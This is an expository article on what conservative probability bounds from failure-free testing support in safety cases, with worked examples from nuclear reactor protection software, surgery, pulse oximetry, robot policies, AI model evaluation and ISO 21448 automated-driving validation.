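# What a conservative probability bound licenses a deployer or regulator to conclude

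## What a probability bound states

A probability bound is a limit that someone claims a probability does not cross. An engineer may claim that a reactor's shutdown system fails at most one in a thousand of the times it is needed. A surgeon may claim that at most 3% of patients suffer a given complication, and an AI developer may claim that at most one prompt in 200 draws a harmful reply from a model. These are upper bounds on harm. Each can also be stated as a lower bound on safety, since a system that fails at most 0.001 of the time works at least 0.999 of the time.

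People use bounds because they can't determine the probability itself. Dangerous failures are rare and tests are finite, so a good system will often complete its whole test without a failure. That clean record supports a claim about how high the failure rate could be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

Such claims are mostly used in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. British nuclear sites must have one as a condition of their licence. In its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), written for its inspectors, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks that the case identify what is uncertain and apply enough conservatism to make up for it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, apply the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI models.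 They divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective may be a numerical limit on a probability, in which case the evidence has to establish a bound. In their example, the developer has to show that the system's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.

### Chance in the world and doubt about the system

For a system that acts only when called on, such as an airbag or an emergency shutdown, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is called on.

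For software, the chance in a failure probability lies in which inputs arrive. Suppose a fault makes a shutdown program mishandle certain pipe breaks, and those breaks make up 4 in every 10,000 demands that the plant produces. The pfd is 0.0004, even though the program's response to each particular break never varies. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall experts who, thirty years earlier, had dismissed software reliability as meaningless because a program that fails on some input will fail on that input every time. The view that the chance lies in the inputs has since prevailed.

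This chance in the world is called aleatory uncertainty, and uncertainty that comes from what people don't know is called epistemic. The pfd in the example is 0.0004 whether or not anybody has found the fault, but an assessor who has not found it is unsure what the pfd is. Testing reduces the assessor's uncertainty but does not change the pfd. Bishop and colleagues point out that with unlimited representative tests and a perfect judge of the results, an assessor could estimate the pfd as accurately as they liked. The next demand would still have that probability of failure. A claim such as "pfd below 0.001, with 99% confidence" includes both kinds of uncertainty. The 0.001 is about chance in the world, and the 99% is about the state of the evidence.

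### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the pfd. The chance of getting through one demand is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent demands is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. So after a clean run one can ask which values of p would have made it a fluke, and rule them out. The confidence level C fixes what counts as a fluke; at 95%, it is anything less likely than 1 in 20. The upper bound is the value of p right on the edge:

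(1 − p)^n = 1 − C, which gives p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n).

Every larger p would have made the clean run less likely still.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives p ≈ −ln(1 − C)/n. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the 95% bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero in a series of more than 30 patients. For example, 100 operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 3%. At 99% confidence, the constant is 4.6 instead of 3.

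| Trials, all without failure | Upper bound at 95% | Upper bound at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 0.098 | 0.147 |
| 299 | 0.0100 | 0.0153 |
| 520 | 0.0057 | 0.0088 |
| 2,100 | 0.0014 | 0.0022 |
| 2,995 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |
| 4,603 | 0.00065 | 0.0010 |

The counts of 29, 299 and 2,995 from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, are the numbers of clean trials that bring the 95% bound under 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the same bounds for the 520 and 2,100, which are sizes of prompt sets for probing AI models. Each tenfold cut in the bound requires about ten times as many clean trials. A developer would need about 30 million system-years without an event to support the objective of one in ten million per year at the 95% level from clean trials alone.

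### 4,603 demands on a reactor protection system

The standard worked example is based on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that relies on software to shut its reactor down in an emergency. The original requirement was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 0.0001, but according to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review then found that 0.001 was sufficient, partly because the station also had a simpler hardware system that could provide more of the protection. The regulator accepted the revised figure on qualitative grounds, such as the quality of the production process.

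*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes how the utility separately volunteered a statistical test. All parties agreed that the utility's simulator could generate demands like those of real operation. The test required the software to handle 5,000 of these demands without a failure.

If the probability of failure on demand (pfd) were exactly 0.001, the chance of surviving n demands without a failure would be 0.999^n. This chance first drops below 1% at n = 4,603, so 4,603 failure-free demands support the claim "pfd below 0.001" at 99% confidence, and 5,000 are more than enough. With one failure, the same claim would require 6,636 demands in total, according to Littlewood and Wright. There would also be the separate question of whether a regulator would license software with a known fault.

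### Two readings of "99%"

The 99% can mean two different things.

If the 99% is a confidence level, it means that at least 99% of the bounds the procedure produces over many uses will be correct. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is a fixed number, and the 99% applies to the bounds the procedure might have produced.

A degree of belief belongs to the claim itself. It is the probability that an assessor assigns to "the pfd of this system is below 0.001", given everything the assessor knows. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, read every probability in a safety case this way, because the evidence comes partly from data and partly from expert judgement and they want one scale for both. The price is that the assessor needs a prior, meaning a spread of belief over the possible pfds before the test begins. Littlewood and Wright use the uniform prior, which treats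 all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean demands, the belief that the pfd is below some value p₀ then works out at

1 − (1 − p₀)^(n+1).

This is the earlier formula with n + 1 in place of n. The uniform prior has exactly the same effect as one additional failure-free demand, so the number required falls from 4,603 to 4,602. Littlewood and Wright prove that the difference remains one demand however many failures occur in the test.

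The distinction matters even though the numbers are close here, because their agreement depends on the uniform prior. Suppose 10,000 protection systems all have a pfd of 0.002, twice what the claim allows. Each undergoes 4,603 demands, and a 99% bound is computed from its results. By luck, about one system will have no failures, and its bound of 0.001 will be false. The others will fail at least once and receive higher bounds, nearly all of them true, so the procedure is still right more than 99 times in 100. But an assessor who knew how these systems were made would give no credence to the claim about the one that passed.

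There is also no single prior that represents knowing nothing. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on values near 0 and near 1, and it requires only about 3,300 clean demands for 99% belief. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has occurred, and recommends a prior based on what the assessor knows. That seems right for a safety case, where the assessor usually knows a good deal about who built the system and how. Two honest assessors can therefore reach different degrees of belief from the same 4,603 demands, while the confidence level is 99% for both.

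### What the example assumes

The figure of 4,603 depends on four assumptions: each outcome is correctly judged a success or a failure, the demands are sampled as they would occur in real use, they are independent of one another, and the system does not change. Much the same conditions appear in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, and in ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023).

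Engineers call the judge an oracle. It has to report a failure whenever there is one and never otherwise. ONR warns inspectors that building an oracle can be difficult. If the oracle misses half of all failures, a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.002, because the clean record covers only the failures it would have detected.

Sampling test demands as they would occur in real use requires a model of that use. For the reactor test, the engineers listed the types of demand, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and then varied details such as the size and location of the break. Each type and detail needed a probability. If the list omits some kind of accident, the bound doesn't cover it, however many test demands the system survives.

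Trials are independent if the result of one has no bearing on the result of another. Littlewood and Wright thought this a reasonable assumption for the reactor, because real demands come far apart in time and the system probably keeps no memory of earlier demands after it restarts. Testing can easily violate the assumption. For example, running 50 different demands 92 times each produces 4,600 runs but far fewer independent trials.

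The system in use has to be the version that passed, in the same configuration. Repairs complicate this because a botched fix could raise the pfd without limit, and Littlewood and Wright concede that their model makes no allowance for one.

If all four assumptions hold, the only remaining epistemic uncertainty comes from the test being finite, and the formula accounts for that. In practice, the assessor will not be sure that they hold. Assumption doubt is the probability that something the bound depends on is false. It lowers the assessor's belief in the claim below 99%, and running more demands of the same kind does little to reduce this doubt.

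### How far the bound may lie from the truth

Suppose the assumptions do hold and all 4,603 demands succeed. The bound is 0.001 whether the true pfd is 0.0009 or zero. The looseness of a bound is its distance from the true probability, and here nobody knows whether that distance is a tenth of the bound or all of it. The record provides some evidence, because a perfect system is certain to produce a clean run, while a system with a pfd of 0.0009 would produce one less than 2% of the time. But how much this should change an assessor's view again depends on the prior, which the confidence bound does not use.

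Some of a bound's looseness is deliberate. In ONR's guide, a "conservatively estimated" failure probability is one at 95% to 99% confidence. Models of a whole plant's risk usually use a best estimate, at 50% confidence. Under the guide, supporting a pfd of 0.0001 takes about 46,000 clean tests at the conservative level and about 7,000 at the best-estimate level. Under the same assumptions, the same 46,000 clean tests support a bound of 0.0001 at 99% confidence and one of about 0.000015 at 50%. These bounds differ by a factor of more than six, and neither is the true pfd.

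A conservative figure, if wrong, overstates risk, but only for a stated quantity and under stated assumptions. Littlewood and Wright show why this matters with software that fails during its test and is then repaired. One proposal was to treat the repaired version as a new system and repeat the test, with no credit for the demands already survived. This can be less strict than their calculation with the uniform prior. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, that calculation requires 5,635 further demands without failure, rather than the original 4,602, because an early failure is evidence of a poor system. Repeating the original test is stricter only if the failure comes after demand 2,033.

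A true pfd of exactly zero is also possible, and Bloomfield and colleagues treat it as a different sort of claim from a pfd of, say, one in ten billion. A pfd of zero means that the system has no faults of the relevant kind, and an exhaustive analysis of a small program might support that without any statistics. Someone who claims one in ten billion accepts that the system has faults but believes they almost never cause a failure. No feasible number of failure-free tests could distinguish between the two.

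## Conclusions that follow from a bound and conclusions that do not

Deployers and regulators usually want a bound to judge whether a system is safe enough, whether it is safer than a competing system, or how many people it will harm. Even if all the assumptions behind the bound hold, several of the conclusions that people commonly draw from it do not follow.

### Meeting a criterion and missing one

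The acceptance criterion is the highest tolerable risk, fixed before anyone judges the evidence. Suppose it is a 0.001 probability of harm per use. If the upper bound on a system's probability of harm per use is 0.0008 at 95% confidence, the system meets the criterion at 95% confidence. This holds even if the bound is very loose, because a true probability below the bound is even further below the criterion.

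An upper bound above the criterion does not show that a system misses the criterion. A system that gets through 1,000 uses without harm has a 95% upper bound of 0.003, three times the criterion, but it may never cause harm. To show that a system misses the criterion, an assessor needs a lower bound on harm that is above it. In 1,000 uses, that takes at least four harms at the 95% level. A system exactly at the criterion has a less than 2% chance of causing four or more harms, but an 8% chance of causing three or more. Three or fewer harms would therefore be inconclusive, and no result of this test could show that the system meets the criterion. Tests of what an AI model can do raise a similar problem, because a demonstrated ability is a lower bound on capability and a safety case needs an upper bound.

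Systems that meet the criterion can also miss the target in longer tests. A run of 2,995 uses without harm would lower the bound to 0.001. A system with a true probability of 0.0005, half of what the criterion allows, has only a 22% chance of completing that run without harm. Even a system ten times safer than the criterion requires fails about one time in four. A single harm in 2,995 uses gives an observed rate of about 0.0003, well under the criterion, but raises the upper bound to about 0.0016.

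Medical researchers use a formal version of this three-way result in noninferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by less than a margin fixed in advance. The new treatment is noninferior if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below the margin, and inferior if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval contains the margin, the trial is inconclusive. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, applied these rules to 182 comparisons from five leading medical journals. The new treatment was noninferior in 144. Of the other 38, only 4 showed it to be inferior and 34 were inconclusive.

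An inconclusive result can still show that a new treatment is worse than the old one. In 15 of those 34, the new treatment was statistically significantly worse, though not demonstrably by more than the margin. In one trial comparing antibiotics with surgery for appendicitis, treatment failed 27 percentage points more often with antibiotics, with a 95% interval of roughly 21 to 33. The margin was 24 points, which lies inside that interval, so the rules make the result inconclusive. Aberegg and colleagues argue that such rules favour new treatments, and a regulator who looked only at the verdict would miss most of what that trial found.

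### Reading a bound as a best estimate

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates cancer risks at the low doses people meet in daily life, often from animals that received high doses, and its standard procedure produces an upper limit. EPA (1986) cautioned that this limit is not necessarily a realistic prediction. The true risk is unknown and may be as low as zero, so the 1986 guidelines call for the whole range of possible risks. A later EPA page adds that the actual risk is probably lower than the upper bound but may be higher. These bounds aren't true confidence limits, because they depend on assumptions about low doses that nobody has quantified.

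Reading a bound from testing as an estimate also creates false trends. The bound falls from 0.03 after 100 uses without a failure to 0.0003 after 10,000, so someone who makes this mistake will see a hundredfold improvement in a system that has not changed.

### Ranking two systems by their bounds

A higher lower bound on success does not establish that one robot is more reliable than another. Suppose one robot succeeds in all of its 50 trials and another succeeds in 980 of 1,000. At one-sided 95% confidence, the lower bound on success is about 94.2% for the first robot and 97.1% for the second. The first robot's bound is lower because it had fewer trials, even though it never failed.

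The second robot has the better bound mainly because it has had twenty times as many trials. Its true success rate is probably close to 98%, while the first robot's could be anywhere from 94.2% to 100%. If the two robots were equally reliable, and 20 failures fell at random among the 1,050 trials, all 20 would fall on the second robot about 37% of the time, so the data do not show which robot is more reliable. An assessor who started from the uniform prior for both would be about 65% sure that the first robot is better, even though its bound is worse. With a little over 100 trials without a failure, instead of 50, the first robot would have the better bound.

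Bounds from different publications may not follow the same convention. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower bound of 83.2% under the two-sided 95% convention. The one-sided convention gives 86.1% for the same record. Two laboratories with identical robots and results could therefore publish bounds about three percentage points apart.

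A safe way to rank two systems by their intervals is to require that the lower bound for one lie above the upper bound for the other. This is often stricter than necessary. For example, if two robots fail 20 and 38 times in 1,000 trials each, their two-sided 95% intervals for the failure rate overlap, running from 1.2% to 3.1% and from 2.7% to 5.2%. But a direct test of the difference shows that equally reliable robots would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

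*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) recommends direct tests for this reason. It ranks robot policies, the learned programs that control robots. Researchers usually compare these policies on only 20 to 30 hardware trials each, so a few lucky successes can reverse the order of two similar policies. The method tests every pair directly, gives more trials to pairs that are hard to separate, and limits the probability of getting even one pair wrong, though it may leave some pairs undecided. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier methods with comparable guarantees.

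A good comparison also starts both policies from the same conditions, so that a lucky set of starting positions can't favour one of them. The result then depends on how often the two policies disagree within these matched pairs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, says 57 matched pairs are needed to distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points; smaller differences require more pairs.

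Bounds that come from theory can also mislead because the method may be looser for some systems than for others. A generalization bound, for example, gives an upper limit on how often a trained model will err on new data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that certain types of these bounds can't be close to the true error rate in every case when a model has very many parameters for its amount of data. So one model may have a worse bound than another even though it makes fewer errors.

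### The average and the individual case

A test over a mix of users or conditions gives a bound on the average rate of harm over that mix. Suppose the bound is 0.001, and one group accounts for 1% of uses. If all the harm falls on that group, the average is a hundredth of the group's rate, so the group's rate could be as high as 0.1. In general, a bound b on the average implies a bound of b/w for a group whose share of uses is w. For a small group, this bound is often too weak to be useful.

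Pulse oximeters, for example, are fingertip devices that estimate blood oxygen saturation as a percentage. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* describes the usual accuracy figure, which combines the mean error M with the spread of the errors SD as √(M² + SD²). In its 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for a figure below 3%, and *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* tested three devices against that limit. A device that reads 1.5 percentage points too high on average, with a spread of 2 points, would score 2.5% and pass. A regulator can't tell from the score alone which patients get the errors, or whether the readings are too high or too low.

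Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five devices that England's health service had supplied for home use. They compared the readings with arterial blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. The difference in missed cases was much larger. When the blood sample showed a saturation of 92% or less, the devices still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin, depending on the model. The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) revises the agency's testing advice partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation.

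The mix of driving conditions can also change while the system stays the same. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) describes a hypothetical automated vehicle that drives in five kinds of conditions. Its expected probability of an accident per mile is 0.0066 in the worst conditions and 0.0013 in the best. If it drives 10% of its miles in the worst conditions and 40% in the best, the average is 0.0023. Swapping those two shares raises the average to 0.0039.

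In a second example, the vehicles drive 500 miles without an accident. The assessor had expected a tenth of the driving to be in the worst conditions, but 127 of the miles were. A model that treats all miles alike now gives a lower expected accident rate. In Popov's model, which treats the conditions separately, the expected rate rises slightly, from 0.0023 to about 0.0025, because the vehicles now seem likely to spend 23% of their miles in the worst conditions. The 23% estimate is open to question, because the testers may have sought out hard conditions, which would make their miles poor evidence of where customers will drive.

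Sometimes the claim concerns cases outside the tested mix. For unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects tested, not trials. Suppose a robot hand picks up each of five objects 200 times without dropping one. The 1,000 clean trials bound the chance of a drop at 0.003 for those five objects. But they provide a sample of only five objects, so the hand could still fail on up to 45% of similar objects.

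*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a guarantee can hold for each individual in a related problem, putting a range around a prediction so that the range contains the true value with a set frequency. Existing methods achieve this frequency on average over a population, but no method can guarantee it exactly for every individual without assumptions about how the data are distributed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook on such methods, describes a workable compromise in which the frequency is guaranteed within large groups that the assessor defines in advance. A tester can do the same with failure rates, but each group then needs its own trials. A bound of 0.001 takes 2,995 failure-free trials per group, and a group that nobody defined gets no bound of its own.

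### From one use to many

Let b be an upper bound on the probability of harm in each use. The expected number of harms over N uses is the sum of N probabilities, none larger than b, so it is at most N × b. With b = 0.0001 and a million uses, the expected number is at most 100. This holds whether or not the uses are independent, because expected values add either way. The chance of at least one harm is also at most N × b, which is informative only when N × b is below 1.

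Dependence between failures affects how the harms are spread. Suppose a faulty update has a 0.0001 chance of disabling all 10,000 devices in a fleet at once, and otherwise disables none. The expected number of disabled devices is one, the same as if each device failed independently with that probability. But with the update, either all 10,000 devices fail or none do.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers test language models with hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a bound of one in a million per query allows an expected 1,000 harms daily. If query i produces a harmful reply with probability pᵢ, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harm over n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Much of this risk often comes from a few queries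 with unusually high probabilities. Suppose one query in 100,000 always produces a harmful reply. A test of 1,000 random queries has about a 1% chance of including such a query, but a million uses will include about ten.

A further difficulty arises when the assessor is unsure of the rate itself. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system's probability of harm is 0.000001 per use, but sees a 1% chance that it is 0.01. The average is

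0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101.

The assessor needs only this average for a single use, but for 10,000 uses it matters a great deal whether 0.000101 is a known rate or an average over two possibilities. The table assumes that the uses are independent at any given rate.

| Over 10,000 uses | Rate known to be 0.000101 | 99% belief in 0.000001, 1% in 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harms | 1.01 | 1.01 |
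| Chance of no harm | 36% | 98% |
| Chance of ten or more harms | about 1 in 8 million | 1% |
| Chance of 80 or more harms | practically none | just under 1% |

The expected number of harms is the same in both columns, but in the second it comes almost entirely from a 1% chance of about a hundred harms. Someone who treated the average as a known rate would prepare for one or two harms, which is an unlikely outcome, and would ignore the possibility of a hundred.

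The assessor in this example could also honestly report a bound of 0.000001 with 99% belief. Multiplying that bound by 10,000 gives 0.01 expected harms, which is one hundredth of the correct figure. The product N × b limits the expected harms only if the bound is true, and here nearly all the expected harm comes from the 1% chance that it is false.

Experience can quickly show which rate is more likely. If the first use causes harm, the assessor's probability for the higher rate rises from 1% to 99%. At the higher rate, the first harm would come after about 100 uses on average, so a deployer who notices it and stops could avoid most of the other harms. This is one argument for extending use in stages.

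### Conservative for one quantity and not for another

Replacing an uncertain rate with a high fixed one is cautious for some questions but not for others. Suppose the assessor in the last example used a fixed rate of 0.001, about ten times the average. The expected number of harms would be ten instead of one, and the chance of at least one harm would be nearly 100% instead of 2%. Both figures are cautious. But the chance of 80 or more harms would be practically zero, whereas the assessor actually believes it is almost 1%.

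The same problem affects priors. An assessor who can't specify a whole prior may still be able to state part of one, for example 99% belief that the pfd is below 0.0005. Many priors fit that statement, and a cautious analyst looks for the one that gives the worst answer. Bishop and colleagues did this for the chance of failure on the next demand. They warn against using the resulting figure, y*, to calculate the chance of surviving m future demands as (1 − y*)^m. A different prior may be the worst one for that question, so the analyst has to search again.

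The rejected shortcut, inserting the average p into (1 − p)^m, errs on the cautious side for survival. Because (1 − p)^m is a convex function of p, its average over uncertain values of p is never less than its value at the average p. But the result can be far more pessimistic than anything the assessor's beliefs allow, as with the 36% and 98% in the table. Inserting the average can also understate the chance of a great many harms.

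Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call this kind of conservatism "relative, not absolute" and calculate how many more test demands it requires. Under the uniform prior, the same 4,602 clean demands support a 99.0% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, a 90.2% chance for the next 500 and an 82.2% chance for the next 1,000. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to a pfd below 0.000001, between 0.000001 and 0.0001, and above 0.0001. The worst prior consistent with those three probabilities is different for each claim, so the claims require 46,861, 49,322 and 51,882 clean demands respectively.

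A worst case can also be too pessimistic to be informative. If the software has failed at least once and the assessor has divided the possible pfds into only two ranges, the worst-case chance of surviving future demands is zero, however many demands have succeeded. This result is no reason to think that the software is bad, and Salako and Muhammad defend it as a fair reflection of weak evidence.

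The result depends on the model as well as the prior. After the 500 accident-free miles in Popov's example, a conservative method that treated all miles alike gave 92.6% belief that the accident rate was below 0.003 per mile. His own model, which kept the five conditions separate and did not search for a worst case, gave 76.3%.

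## Setting a tolerable risk and deriving a test target: automated driving

Someone has to choose an acceptance criterion before a bound can be compared with it. For automated vehicles, the main guide is ISO 21448, an international standard from June 2022. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk when a vehicle function works as built but its specification or performance falls short. For example, ISO 21448 applies when a working camera can't make out a white lorry against a bright sky, while an older standard, ISO 26262, applies when a loose wire makes the camera go dark.

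### From hazard to validation target

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard's procedure to automatic emergency braking. A car with such a system sometimes brakes when nothing is in the way, and a car behind may run into it. In the standard's terms, this needless braking is a hazardous behaviour. Engineers ask whether the people involved can generally control the resulting situation, and whether it is generally harmless. Here both answers are no, so the engineers need an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk.

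The engineers derive the criterion from a benchmark. In the standard's example, the system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Suppose a country's cars cover 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 such collisions. That is one collision per 2 million km, so the system may brake needlessly at most once in that distance. If the statistics are uncertain, the engineers use the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes the criterion stricter.

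This benchmark is conservative because most needless braking causes no collision. But it is also too generous in one respect, since, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, it ignores the rear-end collisions that the system would fail to prevent. A system that prevents only half of rear-end collisions could meet the criterion and still create more dangerous situations than it removes.

For a limit of one needless braking in 2 million km, the validation target at 95% confidence is about 6 million km of representative driving without any. If the system brakes needlessly during the test, it fails, and the engineers may have to modify it and start again. They can't just extend the test, because that would make it easier to pass. If they allowed one extension, to 9.5 million km, after a single event, a system exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

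ISO 21448 does not require any of these numbers. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) examines the standard's clauses on how to evaluate risks, find weaknesses and plan tests, and finds that the standard allows a manufacturer to judge every risk qualitatively. By contrast, civil aviation guidance requires that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in a billion hours. The paper also finds that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of several other terms, including SOTIF, depend on it. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow the standard but count different things as hazardous behaviour.

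### Grounds for calling a risk tolerable

ISO 21448 lists four rationales for an acceptance criterion, and they can lead to quite different limits.

Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", a developer keeps reducing the risk until the next measure would cost far more than its benefit justifies. The tolerable level of risk therefore depends on the available technology. A risk that was tolerable last year is no longer tolerable if a cheap new sensor would halve it.

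A positive risk balance requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. A braking system that prevents 100 injuries a year and causes 20 would qualify, even if all 20 are cyclists and all 100 are motorists. The standard limits such trade-offs by separately requiring that engineers know of no scenario that puts particular road users at unreasonable risk.

The "at least as good" criterion requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than a comparable existing one. The tolerable risk therefore depends heavily on the comparison chosen. Average traffic includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so it sets a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver would.

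Minimum endogenous mortality starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, that of older children and young teenagers, which engineers usually put at 2 in 10,000 per year. A new technology may add only a small fraction of this, typically 1 in 100,000 per year. For a passenger who rides 250 hours a year, that allows 4 deaths per 100 million hours. Traffic with one death per 100 million miles, at an average of 30 miles an hour, has 30 deaths per 100 million vehicle-hours, though this figure includes everyone the vehicle might kill, not just one passenger. A manufacturer who chose the passenger figure as its target would need more than seven times as much failure-free driving as one who chose the traffic figure.

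Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) write in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that these principles keep the risk no greater than that of a competent human driver or the existing system. That overstates what the cost-based principle guarantees, since by itself it would allow a higher risk if nobody could reduce it at a reasonable cost. A regulator who reads "the risk meets the acceptance criterion" therefore needs to ask which rationale and data produced the criterion.

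### From tolerable harm to hours of driving

Serious harm is too rare to count in a test, so Annex C of ISO 21448 contains an example that moves the target to the hazardous behaviour, which is more frequent. Let A be the tolerable rate of harm and R the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The example sets

A = R × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C).

P(E|HB) is the chance that the hazardous behaviour (HB) happens in circumstances where it could do harm, such as needless braking with a car close behind. P(C|E) is the chance that the people involved can't control the situation. P(S|C) is the chance that the outcome is then as severe as the criterion specifies. The tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour is A divided by the product of these three probabilities.

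If hazardous behaviours occur independently at a constant rate R, the chance of seeing none in τ hours is e^(−Rτ). Setting this equal to 1 minus the confidence level gives the required driving time:

τ = −ln(1 − confidence)/R.

This is the rule of three again, applied to hours instead of demands. Betschinske and colleagues trace the standard's formula to Littlewood and Wright, whose stopping rules also gave the figure of 4,603 demands for the reactor.

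Suppose the tolerable rate of harm is 0.0000001 (1e-7) per hour and each of the three probabilities is 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour is 0.0001 per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher takes about 30,000 hours of driving without the behaviour. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day could finish in a month. Testing for the harm directly would take 30 million hours without harm, or 82 years for the same fleet.

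The saving depends on the three probabilities. If each is 0.126 instead of 0.1, their product is 0.002, and the same 30,000 hours give only 78% confidence.

| True product of the three probabilities | Tolerable hazardous behaviours per hour | Hours needed at 95% | Confidence after 30,000 clean hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 15,000 | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 95% |
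| 0.002 | 0.00005 | 60,000 | 78% |
| 0.005 | 0.00002 | 150,000 | 45% |
| 1 (all hazardous behaviour does harm) | 0.0000001 | 30 million | 0.3% |

The formula assumes the product is known exactly. An engineer could instead use an upper bound on it. If the data support a product of at most 0.002 at 97.5% confidence, and the road test also uses 97.5% confidence, the combined chance of error is at most 5%. The test then takes about 74,000 hours instead of 30,000.

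### Gaps in the derivation

Putze and colleagues found three faults in the Annex C example that go beyond its being a simplified illustration.

The probabilities leave out conditions they depend on. P(C|E), for instance, is the chance of losing control given the circumstances, whatever the vehicle did. An engineer might estimate it from ordinary emergency stops, in which the driver behind can often see the reason for braking. When a car brakes for no reason, the driver behind has no such warning and is probably less likely to stop in time. P(C|E) should therefore also be conditional on the hazardous behaviour, and the severity factor should be conditional on everything before it.

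The example also treats one hazardous behaviour as the only source of the harm. Putze and colleagues describe an automated car following a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car may fail to notice the ice and follow too closely, so that falling ice hits it. Or it may notice the ice falling and swerve badly, hitting the ice anyway or a car in the next lane. Either behaviour can injure people through a collision with the ice, so if each is allowed the whole tolerable rate, the total can be twice what the criterion allows.

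The remaining fault is assuming that the three probabilities are known from field data. For an automated vehicle, they depend on the vehicle. A car whose routing favours motorways, or that can drive itself only behind another vehicle, will spend more time behind trucks than a human driver would. Data from human traffic, or from an earlier model, may therefore give the wrong probabilities.

As a repair, Putze and colleagues propose a sum over every known combination of a triggering condition T (ice on the truck), a hazardous behaviour B (too short a distance) and a hazardous event E (the ice falls while the car is close):

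P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(harm|E,B,T).

Each probability is conditional on everything before it. Suppose two combinations contribute 0.00000006 and 0.00000005 per hour. Each would meet the criterion of 0.0000001 alone, but their sum, 0.00000011, exceeds it. The sum can overstate the risk, as sums of bounds generally can, because it counts an accident twice if two combinations occur together.

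The repair is sounder than the original but takes much more work, because every factor needs its own evidence for the particular vehicle, or a reason why the engineer can do without it. The inequality also assumes that the list includes every combination that can cause the harm. If the engineers never thought of ice on trucks, the sum omits it, and the result is not an upper bound on the harm.

### Ways to shorten the road test

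Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none can fully replace it.

The simplest way to shorten the test is to accept less confidence, since the standard doesn't prescribe a level. A test as long as the average tolerable distance between events gives 63% confidence, and 99% requires a test 4.6 times as long. (Betschinske and colleagues give 4.6 as the ratio between the test lengths for 99% and for the 67% they attribute to the standard's example, but that ratio is correct for 63%.) Betschinske and colleagues found no published defense of lowering the confidence level this way, and they warn that doing so without justification could count as negligence.

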